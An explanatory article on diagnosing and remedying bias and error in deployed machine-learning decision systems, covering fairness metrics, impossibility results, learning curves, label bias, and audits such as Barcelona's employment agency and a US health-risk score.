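# Remedies for bias and error in deployed machine-learning systems, and when they work

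## What can go wrong in a deployed system and where a remedy can act

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rules come from examples. The developer, the organisation that builds the model, supplies records of past cases with known results, and the program computes a pattern from them that it can apply to new cases. Banks apply such models to loan applications, courts to defendants, hospitals to patients, and welfare offices to claims. The organisation that uses a model on people is the deployer. A deployed system includes the model in use and the rules and people that turn its output into decisions, so the system can fail even when the model is good.

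When a system makes too many mistakes, or makes them mostly about one group, people tend to propose the same remedies: more data, a corrected model, human review, disclosure, or an audit (an examination against stated criteria by someone outside the team that built the system). Each acts on only part of the system, so which one can help depends on where the failure arises. Researchers have paid relatively little attention to that question. Of the 95 papers that *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) sorted by aim, 75 dealt with finding bias and 56 with reducing it, but only 21 with explaining where it came from.

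### One decision from start to finish

A city office that pays housing benefit might use a model to find claims paid at the wrong amount (Amsterdam tried a model with a similar aim on welfare applications). A man files a claim, the model scores it, and three weeks later he gets a letter asking for his bank statements. That letter results from seven choices, any of which can go wrong.

The office set out to use predictions about individual claimants to decide whom to investigate. That may have been a poor plan from the start. For example, if a confusing form causes most wrong payments, the office needs a better form rather than a model to prevent them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, cites an argument by Wang and others that basing consequential decisions on such predictions is presumptively illegitimate. Their reason is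 that the practice has recurring flaws that technical work does not readily fix, such as giving the people affected little chance to contest the result.

The next step is to define the target, which is the outcome the organisation wants to know about. In this example, it is whether the claim really is wrong. Teams often leave the target vague. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) gave 37 students with some machine-learning training a lecture on how these systems fail, then asked them to analyse one. In the group that chose organ transplants, some members described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, others as predicting who would. A model that predicts who would receive an organ reproduces the hospital's past decisions.

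Nobody knows the true state of every past claim, so the office trains the model to predict a recorded value, called the label, which is whether an investigator once found an error in the claim. If investigators looked harder at some neighbourhoods, the label will show more errors there, whatever the true error rate. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this measurement bias and give the example of using arrests as a stand-in for crime. Arrest records can differ greatly from actual crime. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

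Training data can underrepresent some groups. In ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures, about 45% come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a model trained on it does worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in a picture from Pakistan or India. Even a proportional sample can contain too few examples of a group that makes up 5% of the population. The office might also train a model on claimants from ten years ago and apply it to today's claimants. Such a difference between the training data and the cases in use is called distribution shift.

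The model may fit a single pattern to groups that need different ones. For example, irregular income may suggest an error in a clerk's claim but not in a taxi driver's. A later version of Suresh and Guttag's scheme, summarised in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), adds modelling choices that widen performance gaps already present in the data. Testing may not reveal these problems, because the test records may lack the same people as the training data.

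The model gives each claim a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags a claim. A lower threshold catches more wrong claims but also flags more correct ones. The choice depends on which mistake the office would rather make, and the developer can change the threshold without changing the model.

A caseworker then opens the flagged file. She may read the score as a finding of guilt, or focus on what the model measures and neglect everything else. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) cites work by Green and Chen on how such tools can change the criteria people use.

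The last stage is the consequence for the person flagged. The same unnecessary letter can take up one claimant's afternoon and leave another, whose payment stops in the meantime, unable to pay the rent. In other programmes a high score brings extra support, and a wrong flag does the person no harm. The investigation also produces a new record, which may enter the next round of training data, so uneven checking can reinforce itself. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes this feedback loop in general terms.

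Checking only the end of this chain can miss disparities at individual steps. At Barcelona's public employment agency, women made up 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined each step of the process and found five disparities, including an impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate) of 0.76 in shortlisting for full-time jobs.

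### Error and bias are separate faults

A system has an error problem if it is wrong too often, and a bias problem if its errors or the harm it does fall unequally across groups. It can have either problem without the other.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions ran a system much like the imaginary one. Two-thirds of the housing-benefit claims it flagged as high risk over three years were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). But in the pilot, two-thirds of the reviewed high-risk cases had been receiving the wrong amount, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Flagging so many legitimate claims is an error problem, and it would be just as bad if the 200,000 people wrongly flagged were spread evenly across every group.

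A screening tool can look fair because it fails to assess applicants. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms on fictitious résumés and found that several that looked relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant experience. A tool that gives everyone roughly the same score will show little gap between men and women, but it won't help an employer choose among applicants.

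A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for a minority. Suppose a model is used on 1,000 people, 50 of whom belong to a minority. If it is wrong about 2% of the majority (19 people) and 30% of the minority (15 people), its overall error rate is only 3.4%. Accurate predictions can also do harm. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched that figure but still repeated the stereotype that CEOs are men.

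### Counting the mistakes

A yes/no prediction has four possible outcomes. A system that checks claims can flag a wrong claim (a true positive) or a correct one (a false positive), and it can pass over a correct claim (a true negative) or a wrong one (a false negative, or miss). Most measures of error are ratios of the counts of these outcomes.

The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those for whom the outcome is false, such as the share of claimants with correct claims who get a letter. Precision is the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly, such as the share of letters that go to a claim with something wrong in it. In the British case, precision was about one third. The miss rate is the share of people not flagged among those for whom the outcome is true. Calibration is a property of the score rather than the flag, and it holds when a score means the same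 probability in each group. If 70% of claims with a certain score are wrong in one group, 70% are wrong in the other.

All of these depend, in different ways, on the base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome is true. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 claimants, and the base rate of wrong claims is 30% in one and 10% in the other. The model works equally well on both groups, catching 80% of the wrong claims and wrongly flagging 20% of the correct ones.

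| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 300 | 100 |
| – flagged (true positives) | 240 | 80 |
| – missed (false negatives) | 60 | 20 |
| Correct claims | 700 | 900 |
| – flagged (false positives) | 140 | 180 |
| – passed over (true negatives) | 560 | 720 |
| All flagged | 380 | 260 |
| Precision | 63% | 31% |

The false positive rate and the miss rate are the same for both groups, yet a person in group B who gets a letter has probably done nothing wrong, while a person in group A who gets one probably has an incorrect claim. The office could therefore truthfully call the system even-handed, and a lawyer for group B could truthfully object that most of the letters her clients receive are groundless.

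### Why the measures conflict

American courts use a tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that precision was equal for both groups, and both claims were correct.

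Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the clash was no accident. They set three conditions for a risk score:

- Within each group, of the people who receive a score *v*, a fraction *v* should turn out positive (calibration within groups).
- People for whom the outcome is false should have the same average score in both groups (balance for the negative class).
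- People for whom the outcome is true should also have the same average score in both groups (balance for the positive class).

If a score meets all three conditions, either the available features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. This is true whether a program or a panel of judges assigns the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: as the violations of the three conditions shrink towards zero, the data must approach one of these two cases.

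Chouldechova reached a parallel result for yes/no flags by way of an identity. With *p* for the base rate:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

This follows from arithmetic. In a group of *N* people, where the outcome is true for a share *p*, the system correctly flags *pN* × (1 − miss rate). Multiplying that by (1 − precision) / precision gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people for whom the outcome is false gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, both below 100%, but different values of *p*, their false positive rates must differ. In the example above, suppose a better model for group B raised its precision to group A's 63% and kept the miss rate at 20%. B's false positive rate would then be about 5%, and an innocent claimant in group A would be almost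 four times as likely to get a letter as one in group B.

In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova used, on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the recorded base rates of reoffending were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to that for white defendants, while keeping precision equal, would have meant missing around 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova also cautions that the data record only who was caught reoffending, so if police catch one group more often, the base rates in the identity are inaccurate.

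### What the result leaves open

Under the theorem, a model can still improve on one measure without getting worse on another, though people sometimes read it as ruling this out. If the model in the example improved until it caught 90% of wrong claims and flagged only 10% of correct ones, precision would rise from 63% to 79% in group A and from 31% to 50% in group B. Every measure would improve for both groups, and the gap in precision would narrow slightly.

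Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, generalized this. For a yes/no outcome and a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they showed that the weighted sum of the gaps in calibration and in both kinds of balance equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the group is spread between people with the outcome and people without it. The sum therefore shrinks when accuracy improves and grows when a fix reduces accuracy. A fix that leaves accuracy unchanged only moves the gap from one measure to another. In their tests on the COMPAS data, methods from two standard fairness toolkits tended to lower one gap while raising another. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel in the sum, and any errors in the labels carry over into it.

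Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, disagree with this more optimistic view. They object that the field uses "bias" both for a deviation from the true value and for a difference between groups, and they argue that where groups really differ, making outcomes similar always reduces accuracy. Their objection to the terminology is fair. Their argument about accuracy holds for equal selection rates, because if a perfect model would flag 30% of group A and 10% of group B, equalizing those rates would introduce errors. But it does not hold for equal error rates, since a perfect model makes no errors in either group.

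In practice, no one needs exact equality either. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, miss rate and precision that the identity permits, in steps of one percentage point. Requiring exact equality between groups left 3,640 combinations, while a tolerance of ten points left 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained as long as base rates differed by less than 20 points. Results on real data were mixed. A suitable selection existed for a Taiwanese loan dataset with base rates of 21% and 24%, however many people were selected, but none existed for a Ukrainian school examination with rates of 27% and 9%. The search also used the true outcomes, which no deployer has when making the selection, so it shows whether an acceptable selection exists, not whether a model could find it.

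Base rates can also change, because people may adjust their behavior in response to the system. The theorems take base rates as given, an assumption that *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops.

### Cause and symptom

A gap in one of these measures shows that something has gone wrong somewhere along the chain, but not where. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates and marks women down. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings from human assessors who marked women down, and the new records contain the same bias.

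That suggests a test for any proposed remedy. A remedy addresses the cause of a failure if it changes the step where the failure arises and the gap stays closed on new cases. If it changes only the measured number, it treats a symptom. The test requires new cases because almost any gap will close on the data used to develop the remedy.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (2026), by Sariola, Button and colleagues, shows that a remedy can appear to eliminate bias against a group when it is tested against biased decisions, even though the bias remains. The researchers used data from a field study that had sent about 40,000 fictitious résumés to American employers, comparable except for the applicant's age. Younger applicants got a callback 19% of the time and older ones 14%. Models trained to imitate the employers learned this preference and let unsuitable younger applicants through more often than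 unsuitable older ones, by 3.8 percentage points in one type of model. The researchers then applied a common remedy, deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until callback rates were equal. The gap then favoured older applicants by 3.1 points when measured against the employers' own decisions, but still favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points (9.5 in a neural network) when measured against labels corrected for age discrimination. Correcting the training labels as well reduced the 4.2-point gap to 1.7 points.

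The last figure may overstate the remedy's benefit, because the same method corrected the labels for both training and testing. The failure of the first remedy is harder to dispute. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) offers some independent support for addressing the cause of the bias. Modelling the mechanism that had distorted the labels improved both fairness and accuracy on undistorted labels, provided the developer had guessed the mechanism correctly. Guessing correctly is hard, and many of the students Black and colleagues observed blamed "biased data" and recommended using more data.

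Treating a symptom can still be right when fixing the cause is slow or impossible. Relabelling ten years of claims takes months, and letters go out every day in the meantime. Developers also cannot remove some causes. If one group has more wrong claims because its members have less stable work, changing the model will not alter that. Where the law permits it, setting a separate threshold for each group can still equalise false positive rates and prevent some groundless letters, although it does not improve the score itself.

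The fairness measure has to match the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a doctor reads. The deployer also needs labels it can trust. In the résumé experiment, using employers' decisions as labels made the wrong age group appear disadvantaged, and a firm that relied on them would have corrected its system in favour of younger applicants.

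## Finding the cause before choosing a remedy

In 2020 the American lender Upstart agreed to an outside investigation of its credit model because the civil rights organisation NAACP objected to its use of applicants' education. The law firm Relman Colfax found a gap in approval rates between black and white applicants, then looked for a better model only by training versions on different combinations of features. Black and colleagues recount that the firm found a version with a smaller gap and somewhat worse predictions, but the search took so long that Upstart had already updated its model. They think that tools for locating the source of the gap might have shortened the search. Nobody tested that in Upstart's case, but with a diagnosis, an investigator knows which changes are worth trying.

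### Measure the gap and its uncertainty

The deployer starts by counting correct and incorrect predictions separately for each group, using cases that were not used in training. Small groups give unreliable error rates. If a model is wrong about 15 of 50 members of a minority, its measured error rate is 30%, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points (√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*) for a share *p* among *m* people). The true error rate could plausibly lie between 17% and 43%.

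Miss rates are even less certain, because they are calculated only from people for whom the outcome is true. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) trained a model on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. It missed 44.8% (±6.4 points) of the women who did and 38.8% (±2.6 points) of the men. The margin of error on the difference is about 6.9 points, larger than the six-point difference itself, even though the test set included about 6,500 people.

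Gaps can also exist in combinations of groups, such as older women, but each extra comparison raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% even if no real gap exists. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, but it makes real gaps in small groups harder to detect. Merging small groups helps with this but can hide a failure in one of them. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) had so few black, Asian and Hispanic Twitter users that it combined them into one group, and one of its training sets contained no Hispanic men.

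### Split the gap into its sources

Chen and colleagues separate the statistical sources of a gap by imagining that the developer draws many training sets of the same size and trains a model on each. Each person has a best possible prediction, given the recorded features, and a typical prediction, which for a yes/no outcome is the majority vote of the models.

Noise is the error that even the best possible prediction makes, because people with identical features can have different outcomes. Bias in the statistical sense, which has nothing to do with prejudice, is the error that arises where the typical prediction departs from the best one. Variance is the error that arises because each model saw a different sample and so departs from the typical prediction. A group's expected error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

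gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

(For yes/no predictions the noise and variance terms carry weights, which can be negative: where the typical prediction is wrong, some scatter helps.)

Each source needs a different remedy. If variance differs, one group has probably supplied too few examples, and collecting more from that group should help. If bias differs, the type of model is too rigid to fit both groups, and the developer should try a more flexible one. If noise differs, the recorded features predict the outcome less well for one group, and the developer needs new features. For example, payslips might tell a benefit office nearly everything about a clerk's income but very little about a taxi driver's, and collecting more taxi drivers' payslips would not change that. Chen and colleagues prove that where noise differs, a model without extra information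 can close the gap on average only if its predictions are worse than the best possible ones.

### Read the learning curve

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples. Chen and colleagues fit one to each group, with the formula

error = α*n*^(−β) + δ

where *n* is the number of examples from the group. The term α*n*^(−β) shrinks as examples accumulate, while δ is a floor made up of noise and whatever bias remains. Take the simple case in which error is the floor plus 1/√*n*:

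| Examples from the group | Error, floor of 10% | Error, floor of 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 15% | 19% |
| 1,600 | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| 6,400 | 11.25% | 15.25% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 14% |

Halving the gap between a group's error rate and its floor takes four times as many examples. Suppose the majority has 10,000 examples, a floor of 10% and an error rate of 11%. A minority with the same floor would also reach 11% once it had 10,000 examples. If its floor were 14%, its error rate would still be 15% with that many examples, and no amount of similar data would bring it below 14%.

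The developer can draw the curve without collecting more data, by training on random subsets of the existing data and testing on held-out cases (Chen and colleagues averaged 50 trials). The curve makes it easy to see whether a group's error is still falling at the full sample size, but the floor is much harder to estimate. For example, if the error is 20% with 100 examples, 17.1% with 200 and 15% with 400, a curve with a floor of 10% fits exactly. But a slower curve with a floor of 5% gives 20%, 17.2% and 15%, and no ordinary test set could distinguish the two. The curves differ by less than a point at 1,600 examples, but by five points with unlimited data. The method is therefore a reasonable guide to whether the next doubling of the data is worth collecting, but it doesn't reliably show how low the error can ultimately go.

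Chen and colleagues' cases called for different remedies. One used 13,244 book reviews, only 18% of them for books by women. A model predicted ratings less accurately for women's books than for men's (a mean squared error of 0.358 against 0.224). The estimated floors for the two errors were almost identical, which suggested a shortage of examples. Adding reviews of both kinds lowered both errors but left the gap, whereas adding only reviews of women's books could remove it.

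The result was different for a model that predicted deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston. Its error rate among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and the curves suggested that more notes would not help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding features, such as laboratory results and a fuller medical history, but did not test them. Group size did not predict accuracy in these data. Hispanic patients, about 3% of the total, had the lowest error, ahead of white patients, who made up 71%.

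More data would fix only part of the income model's problem. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples cut the gap in miss rates between women and men by 40%, but even with unlimited data, the projected gap was about four percentage points in miss rates and eight in false positive rates. Part of the problem was among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Finer job categories might help there.

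An error floor that differs between groups may come from bias or from noise. Since noise does not depend on the model, a developer can switch to a more flexible model and see whether the floor drops. If it does, bias was part of the problem. If very different models all level off at the same error, missing features are the more likely explanation. Training a separate model for each group raised the error of both groups in Chen and colleagues' preliminary tests, because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

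### Check the label against an independent measure

Chen and colleagues deliberately set aside errors in the labels, which a learning curve cannot reveal. If the labels reflect how hard investigators looked, the model will reproduce their records more closely as it gets more data. The curve will fall smoothly, and a test against those same records will not reveal the problem.

The deployer therefore needs a second measure of the target, at least for a sample. The benefit office could draw claims at random, including ones the model passed over, and have staff investigate each equally thoroughly without seeing the score or the earlier verdict. If the old records show errors in 20% of claims from one district and 10% from another, but the new check finds about 15% in both, the label is at fault. Sometimes a second measure already exists. For example, medical test results can show that past spending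 on patients is a poor label for their need for care.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, give a reason to spend more effort checking labels and proxies than counting each group's members in the data. They deliberately damaged the training data of seven datasets but kept the test data intact. They removed up to all of the disadvantaged group's examples, changed some of its favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how well the other features predicted group membership. Missing examples led to less discrimination than researchers usually assume, while wrong labels combined with features that revealed group membership could do far more harm.

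The combination matters because a model can mark a group down only if the data reveals who belongs to it, and a postcode or a job title may be enough. Ceccon and colleagues measure how much the data reveals by training a second model to predict the group from the other features. A deployer can run the same test if it knows the group of some of its cases. Because Ceccon and colleagues introduced the faults artificially, their experiments show how much damage each fault can do, but not how common it is in real records.

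### Follow people through every stage

A gap may also arise outside the model, and small differences multiply across stages. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, they pass all three at 73% of the men's rate.

The 2026 audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, *Applied and Filtered*, shows how much such tracing can find and where it can go no further. It covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a jobseeker with a vacancy, and follows them through seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms and searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The platform returns matching profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews and decides.

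Behind the near-equal hiring totals for women and men, shortlisting rates depended on the kind of job:

| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

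American regulators use a ratio of 0.80 as a benchmark for adverse impact, but European law has no equivalent figure. The gap in shortlisting rates was widest between the ages of 46 and 55, where analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. Vacancies matched to women paid on average €1,147 less a year than those matched to men, and they paid less in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, did not appear in the data. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

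Some of the findings are weak. Only 285 entries concerned people recorded as non-binary or other, and analysts shortlisted 3.5% of them, against 11.9% for men. None of the 285 reached an employer, but even at the rate for Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, only one or two would have. The paper's tests treat entries as independent, although one jobseeker can account for many, so they probably overstate the significance of the results. Gender was missing from 24% of records, and the data included nothing on qualifications or experience. The paper argues that preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts choose whom to match, but differences in experience still could.

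The audit found that much of the disparity arose at the shortlist but did not establish who or what caused it. The owner of the TalentClue platform withheld its matching and ranking logic from both the agency and the auditors. The platform lets users filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether analysts did so, which search terms they used, which profiles the platform left out, or why analysts rejected candidates. The agency therefore cannot yet tell whether to change the platform or the way its analysts work. It first has to record searches and decisions, and to require access to the vendor's documentation when it next buys such a system.

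Data from a single year could also have misled the auditors. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%, so greater competition for places may have narrowed the gap without any change in how analysts treated women. The paper uses this trend to argue for continuous evaluation with support from outside providers. Its author, Gemma Galdón-Clavell, works at Eticas.ai, which supplies audits and would gain from that advice. That interest is no reason to doubt the counts, but it makes a second opinion on how much auditing an agency needs worth having.

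### Ask whether the system works for anyone

Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that people should ask whether a system works before asking whether it is fair, because a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. They note that auditors of hiring tools concentrate on selection rates and rarely mention whether anyone has validated the product.

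"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" sorts 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 into four types: impossible tasks (such as inferring criminality from a face), engineering faults, breakdowns that appear only after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about a product's abilities. The cases come from a list that journalists helped to compile, so they show the variety of failures but not their frequency. The type of failure affects whether a repair is possible. An engineering fault may be fixable, but neither more data nor a better model will help if the features have no plausible connection to the target.

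A simple test is to compare the system with choosing cases at random. About one in three of the claims that Britain's housing-benefit system flagged was wrong. If one in three of all claims were wrong, random selection would do as well. If one in thirty were wrong, the system would find ten times as many wrong claims for the same number of letters. The deployer therefore needs to know the base rate, the share of all claims that are wrong, as well as the system's precision. Checking a random sample of labels provides the base rate, which is a good reason to do it early. The deployer should also compare the system with a simple rule that a clerk could apply by hand, since beating random selection does not justify much expense.

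### When nobody recorded the group

Deployers can't measure a gap between groups without knowing who belongs to each group, and they often lack that information. European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or gender. Elsewhere, deployers may never have asked, or people may have preferred not to answer.

Failing to notice bias can cause serious harm. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency for student finance used a risk profile to decide which students' grants to check. The profile was a simple rule that gave higher scores to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it put students with a non-European migration background at a disadvantage, and that nobody noticed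 for more than ten years, during which it scored over 350,000 students. The auditors eventually obtained aggregate figures on migration background from the national statistics office, which let them compare groups without learning any individual student's origin.

Holstege and colleagues also tried to find the disadvantaged students without group data. Their program starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the outcome varies most. It then tests the most extreme cluster on students it had set aside, with a Bonferroni correction. The cluster flagged most often contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, which matched the known disparity. But the program formed its clusters from the same traits that the rule scored, so it was bound to find a cluster like this. The link to migration background came from the statistics office. Clustering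 can suggest which group may be disadvantaged, but someone still has to find out who is in it.

Another option is to estimate each person's group. A common American method combines surname and address. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and one of them lives in a neighbourhood that houses three times as large a share of all B members as of everyone else. The surname gives odds of 1.5 to 1, and multiplying by three gives 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82%. This assumes that surname and address are independent within each group. Researchers can also estimate group from what people write. Aguirre and colleagues inferred race and gender from the words in tweets, with accuracies of 82.3% and 83.3% on data similar to their training data. For some users, they compared these estimates with ones based on names. The two sets differed somewhat for individuals but led to similar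 results for the depression models.

Even at about that level of accuracy, errors can hide most of a gap. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population and has a false positive rate of 30%, against 10% for everyone else, and the estimate is right for 80% of each group. Only 31% of the people it assigns to the minority belong to it. The measured false positive rates are then about 16% and 11%, so a 20-point gap appears as less than six points. Errors can also exaggerate a gap. If investigators concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, a method that uses addresses will pick out the minority members who live there and miss those who live elsewhere. Using the estimated probabilities as weights, instead of assigning everyone to the likelier group, preserves more information but does not remove this problem.

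EU law now lets more organisations use real sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The AI Act at first gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends it to deployers of those systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026). In January the EU's data protection authorities had asked for the exception to remain "strictly necessary" and clearly limited, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps that wording.

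Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
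- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The extension does not require anyone to look for bias or to tell a deployer their ethnicity. An agency cannot rely on the exception if it can get what it needs from anonymous totals, as the Dutch auditors did. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties also prevents a deployer from giving the data to an outside auditor, so the deployer may have to run the comparison itself and share only the results.

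## Changing what the system predicts

If a second measure shows that the label is causing the problem, the developer can use the same data, features and type of model to predict something else. This addresses a cause that more data and better algorithms do not remove.

### Why a more accurate model does not help

Suppose investigators discover 80% of the wrong benefit claims in one district and 40% in another, and never fault a correct claim. A model learns to predict their records perfectly. Among claims with a score of 0.2, the investigators would find a fault in one in five in either district, so the score is calibrated to the label. But 25% of those claims are actually wrong in the first district and 50% in the second, because

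share actually wrong = score / (1 − the label's miss rate)

More records from the same investigators would make the 0.2 more precise but leave the miss rates at 20% and 60%.

*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines label bias as a systematic mismatch between label and target that differs between groups. The label may record something other than the target, or record the target less accurately for one group. Random errors do less damage. For example, if everyone's recorded income is as likely to be too high as too low, the errors cancel out over many examples.

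Giving a model more information can even make it worse. Suppose police patrol one neighbourhood heavily, so residents who offend are more likely to be caught. A model that uses defendants' home neighbourhoods will predict arrests better than one that does not, but it will exaggerate these residents' risk of offending. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) derives conditions under which leaving out a feature is guaranteed to improve predictions of the true outcome.

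### Health costs as a label for need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and similar help. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the model's inputs, scores and label, as well as records of the patients' health.

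The model used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The main sample was 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

The system predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

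The researchers then compared the health of black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score because their care cost $1,801 a year less for the same number of chronic conditions. A model that predicted cost correctly would therefore underestimate black patients' needs. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers looked to other barriers to explain the lower costs, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system, and how doctors treat black patients.

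To see how this affected selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably raise the share less, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a model can only predict.

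The researchers also trained three models that differed only in their label, and tested them on the third of the data they had held back. The table shows the share of each total that came from patients in the top 3% of scores, and how many of those patients were black.

| Label | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
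| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of black patients among those selected. This group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, but almost as much of the avoidable spending that such programmes try to prevent.

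Doctors' judgment had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black. Random selection from patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Selecting the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The researchers then contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on its national data. Among 3,695,943 patients, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With so many patients, a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the difference. When the developer and the researchers tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

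That figure may overstate how well the new label works, because health was part of both the label and the test. Patients also need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so counting diagnosed conditions may understate illness among people with poor access to care. Blood tests would have been a more independent check.

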